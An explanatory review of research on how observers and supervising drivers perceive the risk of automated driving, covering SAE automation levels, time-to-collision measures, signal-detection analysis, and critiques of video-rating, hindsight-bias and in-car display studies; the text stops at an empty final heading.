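# How people judge the risk of automated driving that they only watch

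## What perceived risk is, and who has to watch the road

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person feels or judges a driving situation to be. For a long time researchers studied it mainly in people who were driving. Cars that steer and control their own speed have added a second group, people who watch a machine drive, either from the driver's seat or on video. Some are only observers, with no control over the car. Others are supervising drivers, who must watch the automated system and step in when it goes wrong, so judging risk is a large part of their job.

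Perceived risk can differ from actual hazard, which is how likely and how severe harm is. In *Assessing the Driver's Risk Perception During Autonomous Driving*, a simulator study with the carmaker Renault, Gandrez, Mantelet and colleagues (2020) note that some drivers have had anxiety attacks while a parking assistant manoeuvred their car, since it can move too quickly or abruptly for the person sitting in it. The driver may be frightened even though the manoeuvre is safe. A driver can also make the opposite error and feel relaxed when the car is about to hit something.

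### Likelihood and severity

According to Gandrez and colleagues, perceived risk depends on how probable and how severe an accident seems. The usual measure of actual hazard is an accident's real probability multiplied by its real severity. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of a scrape that costs €500 has an expected cost of €5, and so does a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that costs €50,000.

People need not feel the same about those two. Some models nonetheless assume that perceived risk follows the same multiplication. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) describes one, the "driving risk field", which multiplies the driver's estimate of an event's probability by the event's severity. A single rating of "riskiness" cannot test that assumption, because a 5 out of 7 could mean a probable nuisance or an improbable catastrophe, so researchers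 have to ask about probability and severity separately. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) asked viewers to rate from 1 to 7 how probable an emergency was, how dangerous it would be, and how risky the situation was overall.

Actual hazard is also hard to measure, because the outcome of a single drive through a junction doesn't show how likely a crash was. Researchers therefore estimate that probability from crash records over many drives, features of the road, or how the vehicles moved in the critical seconds. When a person's risk rating disagrees with the estimate, the error may be in the estimate.

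Gandrez and colleagues collect several reasons from earlier research to expect people to feel more risk when a machine drives. People accept a risk more readily if they chose it, if they control it, and if it is familiar. A passenger in a new kind of automated car has little control and no familiarity. But as Gandrez and colleagues acknowledge, most of this evidence predates automated cars or comes from manual driving. Habituation also has the opposite effect, because a risk that people have lived with for a long time feels smaller even when the technical risk has not changed. A first-time viewer of a video and an owner who has commuted in an automated car for a year could therefore rate the same scene quite differently.

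### Time to collision, time headway and passing time

Three simple measures turn the motion of vehicles into a number of seconds. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. Take a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h):

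- time to collision = 30 ÷ (25 − 20) = 6 seconds
- time headway = 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 seconds

If neither driver changes speed, the cars will collide in 6 seconds. The headway of 1.2 seconds is the time the rear car takes to reach where the back of the front car is now. Headway matters most when the front car brakes.

Time to collision can suggest that a driver is safe when the headway is too short. Suppose the car ahead speeds up to 25 metres per second, matching the speed of the car behind. The closing speed falls to zero and the time to collision becomes infinite, but the headway is still 1.2 seconds, a gap of 30 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 37.5 metres before braking, so if both cars then brake equally hard to a standstill, they collide.

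He and colleagues note that the inverse of time to collision corresponds to how fast an obstacle expands in the driver's view, relative to its size. In the example, 1 ÷ 6 is about 0.17, so the image of the car ahead is growing by roughly 17% per second. A driver can notice that growth without knowing any speed or distance, so it could plausibly contribute to a feeling of risk. He and colleagues add that time to collision and headway only describe motion along one line, and that researchers have validated models built on them mainly for one car following another.

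For paths that cross, a more useful measure is passing time, the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the next one reaching it. Many researchers call it post-encroachment time. If a cyclist clears the crossing point and a car arrives there 1.5 seconds later, the passing time is 1.5 seconds. Passing time is based on what the road users actually did, whereas time to collision is a forecast that assumes steady speeds. But a car that has to brake hard to avoid the cyclist arrives later, so the passing time is longer and the encounter looks safer than it would have without braking.

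None of the three measures accounts for how severe a collision would be. A car closing at 20 metres per second on an obstacle 120 metres away has the same 6 seconds to collision as the car in the example, but it is closing four times as fast, so an impact would involve sixteen times the energy. Formulas that predict perceived risk are attempts to combine these measures or to add what they leave out.

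### Level 2 and Level 3

How much a supervising driver's perceived risk matters depends on who is responsible for watching the road. The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who performs which part of the driving task. That task includes monitoring the surroundings and responding to events, as well as steering and controlling speed.

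At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but it detects and responds to only some objects and events. The driver does the rest and supervises the system all the time. At Level 3, the car performs the entire driving task, including watching the road, under set conditions such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat must be ready to resume driving when the system signals a takeover request ("request to intervene" in SAE's wording). The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that signal. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, specifies that the person must also respond to an evident failure of the vehicle. But at Level 3 a human driver "has no obligation to monitor the driving environment", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association.

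The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September 2026, has new short descriptions of the levels. The Level 2 description now includes the words "continual driver supervision necessary". At Level 3 the car drives itself within set limits, and a person has to drive only after an alert or an "evident vehicle malfunction". SAE cautions that these phrases are aids to understanding and that the full definitions determine a system's level.

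SAE's J3016 has no category between a system that does all the driving and one that a person must watch. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, said in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that a maker cannot describe a car as doing all the driving if it sometimes errs and the person has to keep paying attention. Such a car does not have an automated driving system in SAE's sense, however capable it looks. Wendling put both Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2, because their drivers must be prepared to take over "with or without notice at any time".

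A system that the driver must monitor is Level 2, but some research papers call it Level 3. Xiang and colleagues collected videos of what they called SAE Level 3 driving, in which the system drives while "the driver only monitors", and they named Tesla as an example. They gave their viewers the same description. Because the driver is supervising, this is Level 2. The study by Gandrez and colleagues is less clear-cut. They assumed Level 3 and asked that the driver be attentive enough to take back control if necessary, which could loosely describe someone waiting for a takeover request. But their procedure included no such request. The simulated car approached a traffic jam, and the participant had about three seconds to judge the scene before the car braked. Findings like these are best read as being about Level 2 supervision, whatever level the paper names.

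The confusion is understandable, since a video of either level shows a steering wheel turning by itself in front of a person. Nor can a viewer settle the matter by watching what that person does. SAE's levels describe the role that the design assigns, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is neglecting the job. One car may even offer features at different levels, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. (What the law asks of the driver is a separate question; J3016 only classifies.)

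### Two ways to be wrong

People driving manually steer and brake partly to keep perceived risk below some threshold, according to a 1988 account by the traffic psychologist Summala that He and colleagues adopt. A supervising driver presumably has the same habit. When the scene starts to feel too dangerous, the driver intervenes by braking, steering or switching the system off, with or without a request from the system.

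At Level 2, the driver's own sense of risk may be the only prompt to intervene. Wendling said in the SAE International interview that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. A Level 3 car, by contrast, has to manage urgent situations itself before it hands over. A Level 2 driver who perceives too little risk misses a danger that the system has also missed, while one who perceives too much intervenes needlessly. Needless hard braking on a motorway is a hazard to the car behind, and He and colleagues warn that a driver who keeps feeling unsafe may come to distrust the automation or refuse to use it.

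Psychologists sort such judgements into four outcomes.

| | Danger present | No danger present |
|---|---|---|
| Person responds "danger" | Hit | False alarm |
| Person does not respond | Miss | Correct rejection |

The right-hand column is easy to neglect. For example, a test might have 50 dangerous clips and 50 ordinary ones. Anna answers "danger" to 45 of the dangerous clips and 5 of the ordinary ones, while Ben answers "danger" to 45 of each. Only Anna can tell the clips apart, but both would score 90% if the test had only the dangerous clips.

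A standard way to separate skill from habit is the sensitivity index d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For Anna it is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and for Ben it is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. Computing d′ requires ordinary clips, because they provide the false-alarm rate. Without them, low scores are also hard to interpret, because someone who rarely answers "danger" to dangerous clips may be bad at seeing danger, or may see it about as well as anyone but be reluctant to call it that.

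Xiang and colleagues left many normal driving videos out of their collection. Every clip they showed either contained an incident (an abnormal event short of a serious crash) or stopped just before one. Their data can therefore show how often viewers anticipated trouble, but not how often they would have expected it on an uneventful drive. Greenlee and colleagues avoided this gap in a simulator experiment, described by Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*. Participants had to press a button for a vehicle stopped unsafely in their lane, but not for one stopped safely. Because the scenes included both kinds, the researchers could see that people supervising a partially automated car raised more false alarms and were worse at telling hazards from non-hazards.

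On a real road, it is even harder to tell necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb rarely learns whether the car would have stopped by itself.

### Ways of measuring it

The most common method is to ask people for a rating after a clip or a drive. This is cheap and works online, but it reduces perhaps half a minute of changing impressions to one number, and the wording of the scale matters a good deal. Gandrez and colleagues used a five-step scale that ran from full trust in the vehicle, through doubts about its capacities, to having had to take control immediately to avoid a crash. Because the scale combines trust, doubt and a decision to act, a rating of 4 is not quite a measure of perceived risk.

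People can use a handset, such as a slider or a dial, to rate continuously how risky a scene feels as it unfolds. The researcher can then see when the feeling rises and how long it lasts, but the ratings lag somewhat behind the feeling, and giving them is a second task that competes for attention.

A cruder method is to have the person press a key when the scene becomes dangerous. This records only whether and when they pressed, but it is the closest of these methods to the decision to intervene. Researchers can also count hits and false alarms, provided some of the scenes are safe.

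Researchers can measure body signals, such as heart rate, sweating and pupil size, without asking the person anything. This is useful because people do not report everything they feel. Gandrez and colleagues found that about 76% of the participants in the Renault simulator appeared anxious when they switched on the automated mode, but fewer than half were aware of it and described it in the interview afterwards. However, body signals also respond to effort, surprise and the strangeness of a laboratory, so a jump in heart rate is weak evidence of perceived risk in particular.

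## Clips of automated driving going wrong, rated before and after the incident

Owners of cars that steer themselves sometimes film the car making a mistake and post the video online. These videos show events that a laboratory would struggle to stage. Xiang and colleagues collected hundreds of them and asked drivers to rate some. They concluded that people misjudge the risk of automated driving. Their first highlight is that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise a risky situation before the incident. The data are useful, but the study's design cannot support the conclusion that people misjudge the risk.

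### The clips

The researchers searched YouTube, Twitter and three Chinese sites (Douyin, Bilibili and Youku) for words such as "Tesla", "takeover", "avoid" and "wrong". They wanted videos that ordinary users had filmed from the driver's viewpoint, showing the steering wheel, the central screen and the road. They found 490 videos and discarded duplicates and those that did not show the road clearly. This left 277 clips of about 30 seconds, each with one incident roughly 20 seconds in.

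Two of the researchers labelled 50 clips for features such as weather, road type, traffic and errors visible on the car's screen, and their labels agreed closely. Four trained students labelled the rest. The team then trained a program, called a classifier, to sort incidents into four types using 15 of these features.

| Type of incident | Clips | Share | Features linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
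| Unstable lane keeping (weaving, drifting over the line) | 85 | 30.7% | Unclear lane lines, blocked camera, type of road |
| Risky lane change or wrong choice at a fork | 118 | 42.6% | Rural roads, complex junctions, unclear lane lines |
| Emergency braking for an obstacle | 55 | 19.9% | Heavy traffic, misrecognised objects and signs |
| Traffic violation (running a red light, driving against traffic) | 19 | 6.9% | Urban roads, errors in changing lane or turning |

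The cars often sounded a warning when they strayed in their lane, and they often braked for obstacles, though not always sensibly. They generally did nothing about bad lane changes and violations, which made up half the clips, so the driver had to notice those problems without help.

The classifier identified the type correctly for 73.7% of the clips, whereas always guessing the most common type would have got 42.6% right. It did worse on the rarer types. With the four types weighted equally, it correctly identified an average of 57.8% of the clips in each type. The link between violations and urban roads is based on only 19 clips and could easily be due to chance.

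The classifier compared incidents only with other incidents, so it cannot show that rural roads and complex intersections are the hardest places for automated systems, which is another of the paper's highlights. Its results indicate that incidents on rural roads are more often bad lane changes than, say, sudden stops. To estimate how often incidents happen there, the team would also need to know how many uneventful hours cars spend on rural roads, but it had set uneventful driving aside. Similarly, the classifier predicted that an incident was less likely to involve a lane change in bad weather. Xiang and colleagues suggest that cars may change lanes less in those conditions.

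The clips are also a biased sample of incidents, because people post only those they think are worth sharing. A small wobble that the driver never noticed is unlikely to be online. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers may prefer to upload the car's faults rather than their own.

Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 videos for *SAVeD* and kept 2,119 that drivers had recorded in cars with driver assistance. Of these, 1,040 show collisions, 602 near misses, and 477 a system error that the driver took over to correct. They warn that the number of clips for each kind of error does not indicate how often it happens on the road. They also left out error clips in which the driver's action was unclear, so the 477 error clips show only drivers who noticed in time.

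### The ratings

For the rating study, Xiang and colleagues picked 40 of their clips at random and made two versions of each. One was the original, and the other stopped 0.4 seconds before the incident, the time they assumed a driver needs to perceive and judge a risk. They collected 480 surveys, six for each version of each clip, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay. Each survey covered one clip, took three to five minutes and paid 50 cents. All the viewers had a driving licence, and most had driven for more than ten years. The instructions asked them to act as the driver and monitor the system "at the level of SAE level 3", although a driver who has to monitor the system is at Level 2.

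Viewers of the shortened clips rated probability, danger and overall riskiness, then described any emergency they thought might happen. Those who expected none described the weather and the number of roads instead. Viewers of the full clips rated riskiness and how responsible the driver and the car each were, then suggested what could have gone better.

The team kept 421 surveys after rejecting those that were incomplete or described the weather and roads incorrectly. The average risk rating was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the full ones. The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip before comparing versions, so the test appears to compare 40 pairs of averages, with each average based on about five people. Based on the test result (t = −2.908), the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 points.

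In 61 of the 189 valid surveys on shortened clips, just under a third, participants named an incident that might be coming. Riskiness ratings were more strongly associated with danger ratings (beta = 0.770) than with probability ratings (beta = 0.299). These betas are presumably standardised, so each gives the number of standard deviations by which the riskiness rating changes when the other rating changes by one standard deviation.

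People who saw the full clip rated its riskiness at 4.47 on average when the driver had not intervened and 4.65 when the driver had. Their average rating of the car's responsibility was 4.30 without an intervention and 5.24 with one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). None of the labelled features was significantly related to how much people blamed the driver. In the open answers, 139 people suggested improvements, of which 88 concerned the car, 43 concerned the driver, and eight amounted to saying that automated systems cannot be trusted.

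Xiang and colleagues take those answers as a sign that drivers expect the car to improve and do not reflect on their own behaviour. That may be so, but the car had usually done something wrong in these clips, so it was reasonable to suggest fixing the car.

### Whether the viewers misjudged the risk

Every clip led to an incident, so the study has no false-alarm rate. In ordinary driving, a viewer who never expects an incident is nearly always right. If a car has one incident per hour, the chance that it begins in any particular 10 seconds is 10 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.3%, so that viewer is right about 99.7% of the time. The instructions contained no warning that the clips differed from ordinary driving in this way.

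Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues (2016), in *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, mixed hazardous clips, in which the driver had to brake or swerve, with "quasi-hazardous" ones, in which the driver could carry on as before. This gave them a false-alarm rate, which they used to calculate d′ for 143 drivers. It differed between learners, novices and experienced drivers. Drivers with a record of offences were worse at identifying hazards than other drivers but knew just as well what the obstacles were, where they were and what would happen next. Some of Xiang's viewers who named no incident may likewise have seen the situation developing.

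The form may have discouraged viewers from naming an incident, because describing the weather is less work than thinking up a plausible emergency and viewers were paid only 50 cents. Rejecting surveys, on the other hand, probably made viewers look more perceptive than they were. About 240 people saw each version, but the team kept 232 surveys on the full clips and only 189 on the shortened ones. Only people who expected no incident were asked about the weather and roads, so only they could fail that question. If all 51 missing surveys came from such people, counting them would lower the share who named an incident from 32% to 25%.

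The probability ratings also suggest that some of the two-thirds of viewers who named no incident had noticed something. The ratings averaged roughly 4, the middle of the scale. Even if all 61 people who named an incident had answered 7, the other 128 would have averaged around 2.5, so as a group they did not rule out an emergency. Some may have felt uneasy without being able to say what would go wrong.

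Xiang and colleagues also had no uneventful clips for comparison, so a riskiness rating of 4.01 doesn't show whether people sensed trouble. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) showed 70 people two real videos of automated cars. In one, the car drove smoothly. In the other, it failed to get through a construction zone, received bad guidance from a remote support team and did not clearly explain why it had stopped driving itself. Perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, averaged about 3.8 for the smooth drive and 5.2 for the faulty one. Xiang's 4.01 is close to the smooth drive's rating, but the comparison is loose because the questionnaires differed. Avetisyan and colleagues used only one video of each kind, so they cannot separate the effect of errors in general from the effect of those two drives.

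Xiang and colleagues also can't show that viewers gave too much weight to severity, because they never measured the actual likelihood or severity of harm and so had no correct weights to compare with people's own. Nor does a larger beta for danger show that viewers neglected probability. Suppose a viewer calculates risk perfectly by multiplying probability by cost, and watches clips in which the probability of a crash ranges from 10% to 20% while the cost ranges from €100 to €10,000. Probability can at most double the risk, whereas cost can multiply it by 100, so the viewer's ratings will depend almost entirely on cost and a regression will give cost by far the larger weight.

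Xiang's clips ranged from a wobble within the lane to a near collision, so severity may well have varied more than probability. People may also have given "dangerous" and "risky" similar ratings just because the words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English.

Nobody seems to have repeated the rating study since. The clips that Zhai and colleagues collected would allow a better study, because their paper also describes how to estimate time to collision from the video. Software identifies the road users in each frame and estimates their distance and closing speed. The method does not need true distances in metres, since the units cancel. In one example, time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds when an oncoming vehicle runs a red light. With human ratings of the same clips, researchers could check whether perceived risk rises as time to collision falls. This comparison would work better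 for collisions and near misses than for a car weaving on an empty road.

These objections don't undermine Xiang and colleagues' finding that 128 of 189 people, when asked directly, named no coming incident, even though the clip had stopped less than half a second before one. Whether or not this counts as a misjudgement, it matters for a Level 2 driver, because someone who sees nothing coming has no reason to prepare.

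### What was visible 0.4 seconds earlier

Some of the shortened clips may have contained no clue to the hazard. Hazard prediction tests usually avoid this problem by showing the hazard begin. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, for example, the screen goes black a few hundred milliseconds after the hazard appears, and the viewer must say what it is, where it is and what happens next. Xiang's clips stopped a few hundred milliseconds before the hazard appeared, so their viewers had a harder task. Three experiments in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* showed that experienced drivers predict hazards better than novices, and that accuracy depends on how close in time the visible clues are to the hazard.

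People can sometimes predict a hazard before it appears. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 24 young drivers excerpts of about a third of a second from 174 dashcam videos, each of which contained a collision or near-collision. The drivers clicked where they thought a hazard was most likely. Their accuracy improved most between two seconds and half a second before the first visible sign of the collision. An ordinary road scene therefore contains useful clues half a second before the danger is visible, which somewhat supports Xiang's choice of 0.4 seconds. But the drivers had to click somewhere every time, so they never had to decide whether a hazard was coming. They also saw the excerpts in successive blocks, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

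A more important difference between the two sets of videos is where the hazard comes from. Many dashcam hazards are other road users, and a driver can watch the side road or parked van from which one might emerge. In 203 of Xiang's 277 clips (73%), the problem was the automated car's own steering or choice of lane. A driver looking through the windscreen cannot see that the software is about to take the wrong fork. "Phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason, is an even clearer case, and Zhai and colleagues list it among the errors in their collection. There may be nothing on the road to help a driver predict it, so the driver would need to know where that particular system tends to fail or get a clue from its screen.

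### Rating a clip after seeing how it ends

People who watched the full clips rated the driving as riskier, but that is not necessarily an error. They were asked how risky "this driving situation" was, and they had seen up to ten more seconds of it, including the incident, such as a car weaving or braking hard.

Some of the difference could be hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines this as believing that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. The paper describes a standard test in which two groups watch, for example, a football match, but only one group sees the ending. Both groups then estimate the home team's chances of winning, and the group that saw the ending must answer as if it did not know the result. The bias is any difference between the two groups' estimates.

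Xiang and colleagues had two such groups, but they did not ask the second to disregard the ending. They also did not ask that group how probable the incident had been, which would have shown hindsight bias most directly. The rise of 0.60 points could be a sensible response to new evidence, hindsight bias, or both.

Moving images make hindsight bias stronger. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) presented road accidents as either computer animations or text with diagrams, and hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations. But the bias reversed when the animation stopped just before the crash. Jarrett (2006), in *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court*, explains that people who saw this version thought a crash more likely than any other group did, including the people who had watched it happen. Roese and colleagues attribute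 this to seeing motion towards an obvious end point.

People rated Xiang's shortened clips lower than the full ones, whereas the result above suggests the shortened clips might have alarmed them more. The findings don't strictly conflict, because people rated the likelihood of a crash in one study and riskiness in the other. Still, the lower ratings would be expected if many of the shortened clips showed no car visibly heading for trouble.

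Knowing the outcome can also distort people's sense of when it became obvious. In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, Calvillo and Gomes (2010) told one group that some of eight animations contained accidents, and asked them to stop each animation once they were certain an accident would happen. Another group watched each animation to the end, then watched it again and stopped it where they thought a first-time viewer would be certain. The second group stopped closer to the accident, so they overestimated how long a first-time viewer would need. Calvillo and Gomes call this a hindsight bias, although the usual bias makes an event seem more foreseeable. Someone reviewing footage of a crash may therefore judge that the driver should have known earlier, or later, than was reasonable.

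This limits what the responsibility ratings can show, because everyone who gave them had watched the incident. Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries judges defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. A fairer test for a supervising driver would ask people who had seen only the shortened clip what they would have done.

### The effect of the car's own display

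Viewers of the shortened clips gave higher probability ratings when the car's screen showed that it had misread the lane lines. The average was 3.94 with nothing abnormal on the screen, 4.03 with misrecognised objects and 4.78 with misread lane lines. Danger ratings rose less, averaging 3.76, 3.80 and 4.05 in the same order. Xiang and colleagues report no corresponding effect on overall riskiness.

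This alone is fairly weak evidence. If the researchers tested all 15 labelled features against three ratings, they ran 45 tests, and about two would have passed the usual threshold by chance. The effects on probability (p = 0.028) and danger (p = 0.033) passed it narrowly. Cars also tend to misread lane lines where the paint has faded or the layout is confusing, which viewers can see on the road itself. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers have to change what it shows while keeping the driving the same.

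Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested 232 people using 24 simulated driving scenes, including a pedestrian stepping into the road and a car running a red light. Each scene had three versions with the same faultless driving but different explanations, which appeared on the dashboard and played as audio. The explanation was correct in the first version, gave the wrong reason for the car's action in the second, and got both the action and the reason wrong in the third. The wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to take control, and less confident in its driving ability, and the more serious errors had larger effects. Since each person saw all three versions, the errors may have stood out more than they would on a single drive. Kaufman and colleagues asked how harmful a scene seemed only after the correct version,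 so they did not measure how the errors affected perceived risk.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring it. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three drives of about four minutes each, during which the car announced what it had detected and why it was acting. On one drive, 1 of 22 announcements contained an error, such as calling a car a van. On another, 12 of 24 contained errors, and the car might report that a green traffic light was off. The errors never affected the driving, which was safe and legal throughout. Perceived safety was still lower on the drive with more errors (3.86 out of 7, against 4.93), and anxiety was higher (3.93, against 2.79). One participant reported that false explanations made them "slightly anxious and likely to want to take over", but that they still felt safe. On the third drive, the car called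 pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", which was too vague to reveal any errors. People felt about as safe on that drive (4.89) as on the nearly error-free one.

These experiments make it more believable that the screens in Xiang's clips affected the ratings. Whether people are right to respond this way depends on the error. Omeiza and colleagues made their errors harmless, so the extra anxiety was unwarranted. But a car that misreads lane lines on a real road may be about to steer by the misread lines, and Xiang and colleagues linked lane-recognition problems, among other features, to unstable lane keeping and bad lane changes. A viewer who raised the probability rating after seeing such problems may have been reasoning well.

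A screen that shows nothing abnormal could also falsely reassure drivers. Xiang and colleagues suggest that drivers feel less at risk when the car struggles to plan a route at a fork and gives no warning. This is plausible, but they did not test it by showing people the same clip with and without a warning.

They recommend constant warnings in complex scenes and telling drivers what the system can and cannot do. A study by Avetisyan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the second idea. Before the drives, the researchers showed some people a video about the dangers of automated cars and others a video about their safety benefits. The videos changed how much people trusted such cars before the drives, but made no significant difference to the risk they perceived after watching them. These videos were general, however, and drivers might make better use of a specific warning, such as that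 the car often chooses the wrong lane at motorway forks.

A display could instead continuously show what the car has detected and how certain the system is. Results so far are mixed, and most concern trust, which is related to perceived risk but distinct from it. In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) marked detected objects and predicted pedestrian movements on videos of real streets. In a small study with 22 people, the markings improved situation awareness (people's grasp of what was going on) but did not significantly change trust. In an earlier experiment that they review, viewers who saw several such overlays at once rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower than viewers who saw none did.

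*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies in which displays of uncertainty had opposite effects on trust. A simple face-like symbol increased trust in one study, while abstract bars reduced it in the other. However, the people who saw the bars also took control sooner, which for a Level 2 driver could easily be worth some loss of trust.

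## One road driven, ridden and watched on video

The people who rated Xiang's clips watched them on a screen, so unlike a supervising driver, they couldn't feel the car moving or stop it. If the same road seems more dangerous on a screen than from inside the car, ratings of clips will overstate the danger a supervising driver feels.

Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, compared the risk ratings of drivers, passengers and video viewers, using an ordinary car with a human driver. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route near the University of Waikato in New Zealand, another ten rode it as passengers while a research assistant drove, and 14 watched clips of it in a laboratory. At the same 13 places, everyone heard a tone and called out a number from 1 (completely at ease, as if parked) to 10 (in immediate danger of a serious accident). The clips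 came from the passengers' drives, on which the assistant kept to the speed limit, and showed dry roads with little traffic.

On average, the viewers rated the risk highest and the drivers rated it lowest, a significant difference (p = .021). The passengers' average was in between. It did not differ significantly from the viewers' (p = .698), and its difference from the drivers' was just short of significance (p = .075). All three averages were below the middle of the scale, so no group was very alarmed overall.

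Viewers gave significantly higher ratings than drivers at only four places, all straight with a good view ahead. The groups did not differ significantly on bends, hills and narrow stretches. Both drivers and passengers rated the four open places lower than the other nine. Viewers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of place (p = .145), so viewers seem not to have relaxed on the open road as the people in the car did.

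That contrast is probably exaggerated. Starkey and Charlton sorted the places by whether the groups had disagreed there, so a place where the viewers' ratings were high by chance, or the drivers' low, was more likely to be among the four. But the gap did vary from place to place before any sorting (p = .001).

The drivers were also older, at 41 on average against 34 for the passengers and 35 for the viewers, and they had held a licence for eight years longer than the passengers. Starkey and Charlton asked the drivers how safe or unsafe they felt but asked the viewers how risky they felt the road was, and a confident driver could feel safe on a road that she would call risky.

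### Whose ratings matched the roads

*Drivers' perceptions of risk on rural New Zealand roads* (2014), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same comparison, suggests that people may underestimate the risk of these roads when driving. The average ratings can't show that, because no rating from 1 to 10 is the correct one for a given bend, and the viewers could equally have been overestimating. Researchers can, however, check whether people rank the places in the right order of risk.

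Starkey and Charlton compared the risk ratings with the Road Protection Score from New Zealand's road assessment programme. The score combines traffic volume with 13 features of each 100-metre stretch, such as lane width, curvature and roadside objects, and a higher score means more risk. The correlation between ratings and scores was .53 for the viewers, .37 for the passengers and .28 for the drivers. None of these was significant, because with only 13 places a correlation has to reach about .55, and chance could easily have produced the order of the three groups.

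Judging by the scores, people in the car may have been too relaxed at the four open places. Those places averaged 11.9, the same as the other nine, and one of them, where the road narrows and has no shoulder, had the second-highest score on the route. By this measure, the viewers were more accurate, since they rated the open places about as risky as the rest.

In *What's the Risk?* (2014), Charlton, Starkey and colleagues had already compared people's ratings with the same kind of engineering score at 77 places. Sixty-nine people sat in a real car in front of a large screen, steered along with videos of rural roads, and turned a thumbwheel to show how safe or unsafe they felt. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the score across all 77 places (.08). Without the 20 intersections the correlation was .77, so on the open road the ratings followed the score quite well. People seemed to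 judge mainly by the shape of the road. Bends, lane width, shoulder width, gradient and whether a barrier separated opposing lanes together accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the average ratings.

The places that people overrated had bends, narrow lanes or wire-rope barriers, even though barriers are meant to make crashes less harmful. They underrated every place that had a narrow shoulder, a ditch or power poles close to the road. Charlton and colleagues suggest that drivers attend to whatever makes a crash more likely. A pole makes the result much worse if a car leaves the road, but it doesn't cause the car to leave. In a separate experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of ten people watching the videos. None looked at a prominent ditch, and on average their gaze did not follow the poles, but it did go to a sign warning of a bend.

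This seems to conflict with Xiang's finding that viewers' riskiness ratings were more closely related to how dangerous an emergency would be than to how probable it was. But people can only consider severity if they notice it, and a power pole is easy to ignore.

Intersections need a different explanation, because they do make crashes more likely. Charlton and colleagues propose that an intersection feels safe because it demands no extra skill in handling the car. The score may also be too high for these clips, because it is based partly on the road's normal traffic, whereas the researchers chose footage with as few other vehicles as possible. An empty intersection is fairly safe at that moment, so a low rating may have been accurate for the clip even if it understated the intersection's usual risk. This doesn't justify low ratings for power poles, which are there whatever the traffic.

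If supervising drivers rely on the same cues, they will be most alert on bends and too relaxed at junctions.

### Photographs, video and driving

The 69 people in the simulator also rated still photographs of 12 of the places. The photographs got an average rating of 3.74 and the videos 3.52, a small but reliable difference (p = .003). For most places, the two ratings hardly differed. A bridge and the crest of a hill looked riskier in the photograph, while a narrow road with a wooden rail looked riskier in the video. The places ranked in nearly the same order in both formats (r = .93), which is reassuring for anyone who collects ratings of dashcam images from large online crowds.

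Charlton and colleagues then had 14 people drive a route past 13 of the places. The average risk rating was 3.44 on the road and 4.03 on video, and the published test found no significant difference (p = .258). That test treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from unrelated places. Comparing each place's road rating with its own video rating, using the published averages, spreads and correlation, gives a p of about .06. The evidence that driving feels less risky than video is therefore stronger than the published p-value implies, but still not strong.

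It also adds little to the 2020 result, because the drivers in the two studies may be largely the same people. Both studies used the same car and route, and the drivers' average age was 41.6 in one and 41.2 in the other.

Within five days of driving, the drivers watched video of their own drives and could revise their risk ratings. The new average was 3.41, almost the same as the old one. If watching on a screen alone made roads look riskier, the ratings should have gone up. However, the drivers had already given a rating and knew that nothing bad had happened, which could have kept their ratings from rising.

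### Why a screen might make a road seem riskier

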